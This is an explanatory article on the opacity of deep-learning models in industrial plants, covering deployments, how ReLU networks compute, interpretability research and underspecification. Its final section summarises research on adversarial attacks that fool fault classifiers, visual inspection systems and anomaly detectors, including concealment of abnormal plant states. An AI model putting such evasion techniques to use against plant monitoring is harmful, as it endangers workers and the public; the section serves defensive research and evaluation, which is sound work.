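# Opacity of deep-learning models in industry: attack surface, formal verification and interpretability

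## What deep learning does in industrial plants and what opacity means

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning built on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from large tables of numbers that training adjusts to fit example data. Manufacturers, refiners and power companies use these networks to find product defects, forecast breakdowns and spot unusual readings, and in some plants to move valves. The networks are opaque, meaning that the engineers responsible for one can inspect every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular output or what it would do with readings unlike those in its training data. Opacity matters more in a plant than in most offices because plant software controls things that are hot, pressurised or toxic, and because engineers can read much of the software plants already use.

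### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue Model, which numbers its levels upward from the machinery. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies matched each level with established and potential uses of AI.

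| Level | What sits there | AI at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers, which run one machine or process | Small pre-trained models, for example for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
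| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models, workflow tools, analysis of exported plant data |

For example, a gauge at level 0 measures the depth of a water tank and sends the reading to a controller at level 1, which opens or shuts the inlet valve according to a fixed program. An operator at level 2 watches the depth on a screen and can change the target. The historian database at level 3 stores the readings, and a planning department at level 4 may use them months later. The lower the level at which a model's output enters, the less time anyone has to catch a mistake before it moves equipment. Language models, the AI that most people know, are used mainly at the top two levels. At the lower levels, the typical model makes predictions from sensor readings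 or images.

### From inspection to control

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each product and a neural network sorts the good from the defective. The network is usually convolutional, a design specialised for images. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, describe one that checks disposable gas lighters for cracks and misaligned parts as they pass along the line.

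Audi has a larger example in its body shop at Neckarsulm in Germany, where robots weld car bodies and stray droplets of metal stick to the underside. Eight cameras photograph each underbody, a model running on the shop floor finds the spatter, and blue lights mark the spots for workers to remove, according to Siemens, which supplies the computing platform. In January 2026 Audi announced that a robot arm had taken over the grinding. So a detection that used to advise a worker now directs a machine. A worker could look at a blue spot on clean metal and leave it alone, and that casual check has gone unless something else replaces it. (Audi calls the system AI without naming the type of model.)

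Predictive maintenance means repairing equipment when data suggest that it is about to fail, instead of on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. At BMW's Regensburg plant, cars move through assembly on carriers that already send data about their own condition. The company's software searches those data for swings in power consumption, unusual movements and barcodes that are hard to scan. When it finds one, it warns the maintenance control centre and leaves it to a technician to take the carrier off the line before it stops production. BMW Group's *Smart maintenance using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that this prevents about 500 minutes of disruption a year, in a plant that finishes a car every 57 seconds. BMW describes the model as machine learning, a broader term than deep learning.

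Other maintenance systems explicitly use deep learning. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network at the rail manufacturer Alstom that uses the power signal of the motors that move railway switches to classify each motor as normal or as showing a type of fault. It also gives the maintainer a measure of how certain each result is. BMW says its next goal is to estimate how long a part has left before it stops the line. Deep networks now dominate forecasts of this quantity, called remaining useful life, according to *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025). Hamilton and Ali (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, reviewed five years of work and found data-driven methods such as deep learning generally more accurate than older systems built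 on expert knowledge, but they list lack of transparency among the obstacles to adoption, along with the need for large labelled data sets and poor performance in new environments.

An anomaly detector models normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it, whatever the cause. Large power plants have thousands of process variables, too many for their few operators to watch. *Performance Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection by Two-Stage Autoencoder* (Taguchi, Naito and colleagues, 2025) tests a Toshiba detector on data from a working thermal power plant. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. One trained on normal operation rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large mismatch signals an anomaly. According to Toshiba, which developed the detector, it raised fewer false alarms than the comparison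 methods and detected repair work that they missed. Toshiba also reports that an earlier detector, announced in 2021, gave warning in one test 6.8 days before a trained operator could have noticed the signs by manual monitoring.

Some quantities are too slow or awkward to measure continuously. Refiners must keep diesel above a minimum flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, but they measure it only in occasional laboratory samples. Between samples, a model can estimate it from temperatures and flows that the plant does measure. Travis Legrande of Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of the software firm Imubit describe such an estimator in the refining journal PTQ (2025). Big West's refinery in Utah used to run its diesel 5–10°F above the specification to be safe. Operators used the model's steady estimate to set a lower target, which cut the excess by about 4–5°F.

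The same refinery also uses a neural network to control its debutaniser, a distillation tower that separates light hydrocarbons from petrol components. The tower was too small for its load and kept flooding. Imubit first trained a deep neural network on years of plant data to imitate the process, then used that imitation to train a second model, the controller, over hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. This is reinforcement learning, in which a training program tries actions, scores the results and shifts the controller towards actions that score well. The finished controller adjusts the heat supplied at the bottom of the real tower and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top, within limits that people set. The two men report in PTQ that throughput rose by 2%. Engineers call this kind of control a closed loop because the controller changes the tower, the tower's new readings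 go back to the controller, and no person has to approve each step.

Google DeepMind (2018) was already describing deep networks that had moved from recommending settings for data-centre cooling to applying them directly, every five minutes and under operators' supervision. ENEOS Materials made the same change at a Japanese chemical plant, on a distillation tower where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. For six months, the operators reviewed the software's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The company then let the software control the valves directly. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, reports that the software has run this way for more than four years, with steam use about 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) calls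 the algorithm Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, so the case is evidence about learned control in general and bears less directly on deep networks.

It is still hard to say how common any of this is. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop faster than they can manage the risks, but he gives no count, and his firm sells the monitoring he recommends. *Нейросеть сможет заранее спрогнозировать возможный выход из строя агрегата* (2026), an article on failure forecasting in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, cites a federal centre for applied AI, which found that 35% of Russian enterprises had experience of using AI and 47% were testing pilot projects. Those percentages cover AI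 of every kind, and "experience" may include a trial that ended, so they are a poor guide to how many plants have a deep network in production.

Each deployment adds to a plant's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or extract information from it. For a model, these include its input sensors, its stored training data, its supplier and any network link it depends on. The points vary with how the system is set up. BMW's carriers send their data to a cloud platform, whereas at Big West the copy of the controller that runs the tower is isolated from the cloud system where Imubit trains the controller.

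### How a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For the water tank the inputs might be the depth and the rate of inflow; for a camera they are the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With two inputs the whole calculation is

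output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Suppose x₁ is the depth in metres, x₂ is the inflow in cubic metres a minute, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the bias is −9. At a depth of 8 and an inflow of 3, the total is 8 + 1.5 − 9 = 0.5, which is also the neuron's output. At a depth of 7 with the same inflow, the total is −0.5 and the output is zero. If a positive output shuts the valve, this neuron implements a sensible policy of shutting it at 9 metres, or somewhat earlier when the tank is filling fast.

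Larger networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next. The bend at zero lets them represent curves, thresholds and exceptions. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

A training program sets the weights of a large network, usually starting from random values. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. The desired output may be a label that a person gave to a photograph, a failure in the maintenance log or, for an autoencoder, the input itself. The final weights work well on the training examples, but the procedure records no reason for any of them.

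### A rule an engineer can read

The traditional way to protect the tank is a line in the controller's program that closes the inlet valve if the depth is above 9 metres. Engineers often write such lines in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram. A colleague can review the line before start-up, and a technician can test it by raising the level past 9 metres and watching the valve shut. If the tank overflows, an investigator can compare the line with the recorded depth and find out whether the fault lay in the rule, the gauge or the valve. An engineer who changes the 9 to 8.5 knows that nothing else in the line has changed.

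The same job could be done by a network with four inputs (depth, inflow, outflow and pump current), two layers of 50 neurons each and a single output. It would be tiny by current standards, with 2,851 weights and biases. Suppose its makers train it on years of records of when operators closed the valve, and it agrees with the operators almost every time on records kept back for testing. The number 9 need not appear anywhere in it. The written rule would close the valve at 9.4 metres even if the pump-current sensor had failed and read zero, because the rule does not use pump current. To find out whether the network would do the same, an engineer has to run it on that combination of inputs, and the result does not settle what happens at 9.5 metres or with a slightly different inflow.

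Plant engineers expect the first kind of answer because of functional safety, the part of plant safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Unlike a wall around the tank, which protects people whatever the software does, an automatic shut-off protects them only if it works when needed. That may be once in ten years, in conditions nobody has recorded. Past performance is weak evidence that it will work then, so engineers want to check the logic itself. Readable logic can still be wrong. The 9-metre rule fails if the gauge sticks at 6, and a large plant has so many rules that their combined effect can surprise the people who wrote them.

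The strictest way to check is formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The precise statement of the property is called the specification. For the tank, it might be that the output is "close" at every depth from 9.1 to 12 metres and every combination of the other three readings within their physical ranges. Anyone reading the written rule can see that it satisfies this. Testing can't establish the same for the network, because even a million successful tests would leave nearly all of the infinitely many combinations untried. A proof is still possible, but it takes special methods and a good deal of computing.

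Such a proof would remove only part of the opacity, because it would show what the network does across that range of readings but not why. An explanation of why the valve closed last Tuesday, in turn, may do little to help predict what the network will do next Tuesday. Opacity also varies in degree, and it depends on the task as well as the network. Big West began with the debutaniser partly because the job was simple enough for its staff to follow the controller's moves, and they came to trust it within days. Legrande and McCloud still list the perception of AI as a "black box" among the obstacles they faced, because few people in refining understand deep networks as well as they understand the linear models the industry has long used.

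## Why a trained network is hard to explain

Refiners have long used linear models. Each is a single weighted sum, so an engineer can read off how much each input counts. A ReLU network also computes weighted sums, but it has a great many of them and switches between them as the readings change. Its opacity also comes from how people build it, the plant data, and the terms on which a plant buys the model.

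### One formula for every on-off pattern

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted total is positive and off otherwise. Suppose an engineer runs the 100-neuron tank network on one set of readings and notes which neurons are on. The neurons that are off drop out of the calculation, and each of the others is now a plain sum. Substituting the first layer's sums into the second layer's, and those into the output, leaves a single formula:

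output = a₁ × depth + a₂ × inflow + a₃ × outflow + a₄ × current + c.

This formula is exact for all readings that produce the same on-off pattern of neurons, called the activation pattern. If the readings change enough to switch one neuron on or off, the five numbers generally change too. Each neuron has two states, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for n = 100.

Most of those patterns can never occur in a network with only four inputs. With two inputs, the readings at which a first-layer neuron switches lie along a straight line. Three lines cut a sheet of paper into at most seven pieces, not eight, and with many lines the number of pieces grows roughly as the square of the number of lines instead of doubling with each one. In later layers the lines can bend where they meet those of earlier layers, which could in principle create far more pieces. Hanin and Rolnick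 (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that this rarely happens. For networks with random weights, under fairly mild conditions, they proved that the average number of patterns is at most about

Nᵈ / d!

up to a constant factor, where N is the number of neurons, d is the number of inputs, and N is larger than d. For the tank network this gives 100⁴/24, or about 4 million. The proof does not fully cover trained networks, but when Hanin and Rolnick trained some on images of handwritten digits, the number of patterns in two-dimensional slices of the input space changed little.

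The number of regions, meaning sets of inputs that share one formula, varies widely between real networks. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, listed every region within a bounded range of inputs. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft, with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, had 39,835 regions. A control network with 8 inputs and 512 neurons had 6,370,164, but another control network with 8 inputs and 128 neurons had only 734. None of these networks came from an industrial plant, but they suggest that the number of neurons alone does not reliably predict the number of regions. Cameras are a harder case than sensors because every pixel is an input, so d runs to thousands and the formula in d hardly limits the number of patterns.

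An engineer can use software to recover these formulas from a trained network. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) does this first for a toy network with two inputs and six neurons, where 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. In larger networks, Sudjianto and colleagues found that many regions contained a single training example, or examples of only one class. The formula for such a region still describes exactly what the network computes there, but it is weak as a statement about the plant because it rests on so little data. They merge neighbouring regions with similar formulas, which leaves fewer formulas to study but changes the model. The number of regions also affects how much computation is needed to prove anything exactly about a network.

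### Weights without requirements

In conventional safety software, developers write down what each part is for. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they link each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. The 9-metre tank rule would easily comply, with one requirement, one line of code and one test. Linking code back to requirements lets reviewers question any line that has no requirement, since it is either left over or should not be there.

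Nobody can link each of the tank network's 2,851 weights and biases to a requirement. Its makers may require the network as a whole to agree with the operators in, for example, 99.9% of recorded cases, but they have no requirement for any single weight. If the network also does something nobody asked for, a reviewer can't find it by looking for a line of code that no requirement explains. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, quotes the aviation study CoDANN II: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

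Once training has fixed its weights, a neural network ordinarily gives the same output for the same readings, so an engineer can repeat a test exactly. *Fifty Years* therefore goes too far, for most models in a factory, when it treats neural networks as non-deterministic. They are hard to explain because an engineer can't trace a bad result to a faulty part.

Test coverage is also much less informative for a network. Programmers usually check that their tests have run every branch of a program, but a network has hardly any branches in its code, since every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. One photograph of a gas lighter can therefore exercise nearly all the code in an inspection system. The branching is instead in which units each input turns on or off, and a test suite may reach only a tiny fraction of those patterns.

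Industrial plants face the same gap when they assess functional safety. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the processes for such assessments as well defined in framework standards, and cites IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Developers can still keep part of the usual record, including the data, settings and training run that produced a network and the tests it passed. After an accident, this record may show, for example, that the training data contained no winter readings, but it will not show which weights made a valve stay open.

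### Whether a neuron has one job

If the designers cannot supply a list of purposes, an engineer might hope to discover one by studying the neurons. If one neuron in an inspection network responded only to cracks and another only to misaligned parts, labelling them would partly explain the network's outputs.

For several years, most researchers doubted that they could explain a network by studying its individual neurons. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a combination of many neurons, so that a single neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. The AI developer Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand.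 Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that researchers train to separate the supposed mixture into cleaner components. The drawback is that researchers then study an approximation of the original network.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find one of the classic examples of superposition in 2019. The essay includes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata considers each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

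Part of the difference lies in how one looks at a neuron. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call it an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how far one looks into a neuron's weaker responses.

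The essay's results on images matter more for factories. Cammarata and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an older image network. Cammarata now finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data but with architectural changes that designers have since introduced for other reasons. If this holds up, some of the opacity in older image networks came from design choices that engineers can change.

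Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result by examining what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it fire. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure describes a neuron's contribution at one moment, whereas Cammarata's 90% describes its role over many inputs, so neither directly confirms the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented something related to the fact,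 so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the components of a sparse autoencoder. That weakens the case for translating a network into such components before studying it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models probably do pack concepts together, but in the shared channel that carries results between layers, not in the neurons. If so, each neuron might be readable while the information passed between neurons remained hard to follow.

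Even if nearly every neuron has one job, there may be too many neurons for anyone to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of outputs from one group of neurons in a single language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic (have more than one job). inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A full account of one token from the largest model would have to cover all of those neurons, however clear each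 one was. The post does not test Cammarata's 90% figure, but its writers plan to do so next.

These findings come from language models and networks for everyday photographs, so they may not carry over to plant networks. A small sensor network has few enough neurons that someone could study each one, but people may have no word for the combination of depth, flow and pump current that activates a neuron in the tank network, as they do for a cat or a car. Inspection networks are closer to the image models that Cammarata studied, but researchers would have to measure whether a network trained only on photographs of gas lighters develops equally clear neurons.

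### Many networks that fit the same data

Studying a finished network also does not explain why training produced that network rather than another. Suppose the tank's pump current, in amperes, has always been ten times the inflow in cubic metres a minute, so an inflow of 3 goes with a current of 30. The table gives four rules for shutting the valve, all of which agree on every reading in the plant's records. The columns show the depth at which each rule would shut the valve at an inflow of 3, first with all sensors working and then with a failed current sensor that reads zero.

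| Shut the valve when this exceeds 9 | Sensors working | Current reads zero |
|---|---|---|
| depth + 0.5 × inflow | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| depth + 0.05 × current | 7.5 m | 9 m |
| depth + 0.25 × inflow + 0.025 × current | 7.5 m | 8.25 m |
| depth + 2 × inflow − 0.15 × current | 7.5 m | 3 m |

No test on the recorded data can distinguish these rules. If a network learns one of them, which one may depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. An engineer who asks why the valve shut at 3 metres can find the coefficient responsible, but there is no further reason why the network has that coefficient.

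In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to how many equally good models can exist for one task. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its current name in machine learning and showed how common it is in deep learning. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. In one experiment, they trained several versions of a network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values. The versions scored about equally on images from familiar types of camera, but their scores varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data. A factory creates similar conditions when it replaces an inspection camera. D'Amour and colleagues took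 their examples from fields such as medicine, genetics, language and image recognition, so their results do not show how large the variation would be in a factory.

Industrial plants are likely to have this problem because physical laws tie sensors together and controllers hold conditions within narrow bands. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a network that forecasts breakdowns of industrial presses from three years of data on current, hydraulic oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature. Several of these are likely to rise together under heavy load. A network that relied mainly on temperature could score as well for years as one that relied mainly on pressure, then make errors when a technician fitted a better oil cooler. Engineers can reduce the ambiguity by varying one condition at a time in plant trials, where that is safe, or by training several networks and comparing them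 on simulated sensor faults. Where the networks disagree, the data do not settle the answer, but agreement is less informative because all of them may share the same mistake.

An operator cannot rely on a network's confidence to reveal its mistakes. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, tested a convolutional network on 1,004 photographs of the surfaces of commutators, which are components of electric motors. It classified 97.4% correctly but missed 19 of the 110 defects. Dong and colleagues then used a confidence threshold of 95% to pick out doubtful results, but this caught only 2 of the 19 because the network had passed the other 17 defective parts with high confidence.

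### Secrecy, skills and retraining

People create some of the opacity. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of the specialist skills needed to read code, and a mismatch between how machine-learning algorithms compute in many dimensions and how people reason.

Secrecy is common in industrial software. A supplier may withhold a model's weights, training data and test results to keep competitors from copying it. The plant's engineers can then only try inputs and watch the outputs, and cannot work out even the simple formula that applies to one set of readings. A contract can remove much of this opacity if it gives the buyer the weights, a description of the training data and a list of the model's components, or gives access to an independent assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement.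 A small plant may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. If the supplier started from a network that another company had trained, it may not know what data that company used, and so could not disclose this even if the contract required it to.

Training courses can greatly reduce the lack of skills. An operator does not need to know how to adjust weights, but it helps to know which sensors feed the model, what conditions its training data covered and what the model does when a sensor fails. Data scientists can also lack process knowledge, and one who has never seen a distillation tower flood may not recognise a dangerous recommendation.

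Neither contracts nor courses remove the mismatch between how a network computes and how people reason. In Burrell's example, a network that recognises handwritten digits, the inner neurons did not look for bars, loops or other parts a person would use to describe a digit. An expert with full access to the weights would find the same. The millions of formulas and the weights without corresponding requirements are also part of this kind of opacity. If Cammarata's results extend to plant networks, they suggest that better designs and tools could reduce it, but not by how much. A contract can partly address underspecification by requiring the supplier to train several versions of the network and report how they differ when a sensor fails.

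Any explanation also goes out of date when someone retrains the network. As pumps wear and suppliers change the raw materials, the plant departs from the data the model was trained on, and the model gradually loses accuracy, which is called drift. Retraining restores the accuracy but can change every weight. The new network may match the old one on every test and still depend on a different sensor, as the four valve rules do.

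A contract can require the supplier to announce each update, keep every earlier version and repeat an agreed set of checks before the new version goes into service. An investigator could then run the exact network that was operating on the day of an accident. Someone would still have to redo the explanation for each new version, which becomes expensive in a plant that retrains its network every month.

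## Manipulated inputs to industrial models

A failed sensor or a new camera changes a model's inputs by accident. An attacker can change them deliberately, and may make the model give a wrong output with much smaller changes than a broken sensor would cause. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, classifies such attacks as evasion, which happens after a model has gone into service. Poisoning corrupts the data that the model learns from.

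### How small changes add up

Take a model that computes a single weighted sum of 50 sensor readings and raises an alarm when the score passes 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the score is now 1.05. An attacker lowers each reading that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each reading that has a negative weight by 0.02. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and it falls by

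50 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.1

to 0.95, so the alarm stops. An engineer who looked at any one reading would see a change of 0.02, which could pass for noise. To get the same effect from a single reading, the attacker would have to move it by 1. If the score had started at 1.5, the 50 small changes would have made no difference, so the risk is greatest for inputs already near the threshold.

Random noise of the same size affects the score far less, because most of the changes cancel out. If each reading moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the score typically shifts by about √50 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.014, about a seventh of the deliberate effect. The ratio of the deliberate effect to the random one is the square root of the number of inputs, so for an image of 10,000 pixels it would be 100. A model that handles ordinary sensor noise well may therefore still be easy to fool deliberately.

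A deep ReLU network behaves like this weighted sum as long as the same neurons stay active. Its coefficients, however, come from multiplying weights along many paths through the layers, so they can be much larger than any single weight. They also change when a neuron switches on or off, so alterations that cause an error on one photograph may have no effect on another. An attacker therefore has to know or guess how the network responds near each input.

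### What the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate which input changes would do the most harm. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's inputs and outputs. Definitions of black-box access vary. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024), the black-box attacker has access to both inputs and outputs. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows only that the plant uses deep learning, because test queries to an alarm system might set it off.

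An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who cannot reach the plant's model may do nearly as well by studying a substitute. Transfer happens partly because models trained on similar data tend to depend on similar features of that data. For example, three of the four tank-valve rules in the last section give inflow a positive weight, so all three shut the valve late if the inflow reading is too low, even though their weights differ. The fourth, which uses only depth and pump current, still shuts it on time.

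Two papers propose superposition as a mechanism behind adversarial examples, since a change aimed at one concept also disturbs any others that overlap with it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. It also finds that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and an image network, suggesting that superposition is at least one cause. Cammarata's more recent finding that most neurons have one main function weakens this explanation, at least for overlap within neurons. The overlap could still lie in the channels between layers, where Linsefors expects to find it.

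### Fault classifiers

A fault classifier uses a plant's sensor readings to identify any fault. Most research on attacking these classifiers uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a standard test case since the 1990s. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used a version with 52 sensor values and 28 types of fault. They trained three networks of different designs, which were right 89–91% of the time on unmanipulated data.

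They then let each reading change by at most 3% of its standard deviation. Random changes of that size left the networks 75–88% accurate. White-box attacks cut accuracy to 46–54%, and a black-box attack through a substitute model cut it to 52–54%. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have done very little to protect these networks, provided the attacker could collect enough of their inputs and outputs.

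The table gives results for one of the three networks, a convolutional network for time series, when readings could be changed by up to 30% of a standard deviation. The last column shows results for the most damaging of four white-box attacks.

| Defence | Normal data | Black-box attack | Worst white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 33% | 19% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 74% | 72% |
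| Autoencoder that cleans the readings first | 77% | 53% | 60% |
| Coarse rounding of the readings | 82% | 37% | 29% |
| Adversarial training with finer rounding | 89% | 74% | 42% |

Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It gave the most consistent protection here, but accuracy on normal data fell from 90% to 77%, so the network made more than twice as many errors even without an attack. Training against changes of a single size avoided this loss of accuracy but protected the network poorly against smaller and larger changes. The combination in the last row kept nearly all of the normal accuracy and withstood most of the attack methods, though one white-box method still reduced its accuracy to 42%.

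Pozdnyakov and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the graded outputs of the first. At the largest changes to the input, the second network was still at least 81% accurate against two of the white-box methods, but only 26% accurate against the black-box attack, which was worse than with no defence. Distillation obscures the information that those two white-box methods rely on but leaves the underlying weakness in place. A supplier who tested it only against those methods could therefore report in good faith that the model was robust.

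Earlier work found the problem in other machines and with tighter limits on the attacker. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, greatly reduced the accuracy of six networks that diagnose machinery from vibration signals, and proposed normalising the data as a protection. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, allowed a black-box attacker to alter only one variable. On Tennessee Eastman data, this attack succeeded nearly as often as a leading white-box method that altered every variable, and on steel-plate data it could succeed more often. A network can therefore depend so heavily on one reading that an attacker does not need to combine changes to several. Adversarial training defended well against these one-variable changes and also made the classifiers more accurate, unlike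 the broader training that Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried.

### Visual inspection

Inspection systems have many more inputs than sensor models, and their performance can drop further under attack. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) tested seven leading detectors in *PatchGuard* using MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of industrial products and materials with and without defects. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random defective product as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored 98.0–99.9% on the original photographs and 0–13.7% under a white-box attack that changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

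A score near zero means a detector ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The test produces such scores because the attacker alters all the photographs, making good products look defective and defective ones look good. An attacker who only wanted to get defective parts past inspection would not alter the photographs of good ones, so the score would probably be less extreme.

Adversarial training is hard to apply to most inspection models because they learn only from good products. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) attributes their weakness to this gap, since a model that has never seen a defect cannot learn to recognise a manipulated one. Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained six existing detectors, which then scored 83.0–93.8% on the original photographs but still only 5.1–26.7% under attack. Their system, PatchGuard, makes artificial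 defects by distorting small areas in photographs of good products, then trains on manipulated versions of both the good and the distorted photographs. It scored 88.1% on the original photographs and 71.1% under attack.

About ten points of that 71.1% came from an addition to the training that encourages the network to use many parts of the image at once. This addition lowered the score on unaltered photographs by only 1.2 points. The larger loss is the gap between 88.1% and the 98% or more that ordinary detectors score, which would affect a factory on every shift.

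Averages also hide large differences between products. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports on a defended system that learns from eight photographs of each product. Under attack, it scored 99.9% on leather and 98.5% on carpet, but 71.3% on metal nuts, 58.4% on pills and 54.0% on hazelnuts, which is close to guessing. On unaltered photographs, it scored at least 97.9% on all five. A buyer would therefore need results for its own product, photographed on its own line. Even the scores on unaltered photographs may overstate performance in a factory, because *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a broader gap between inspection benchmarks and factories, including a shortage of data sets with real defects.

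### Anomaly detectors

Erba and colleagues showed that an attacker who can alter sensor readings can hide an abnormal plant state from some anomaly detectors. The difficulty depends on the detector and on what counts as success. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2022 study on Tennessee Eastman data, counted a manipulated sample as a success only if additional models still classified it as abnormal. By that standard, fooling a network with a memory of earlier readings required a change of 60% of the original sample, and fooling a convolutional network required 111%. The fault classifiers failed after far smaller changes, although the two studies measure the size of a change differently.

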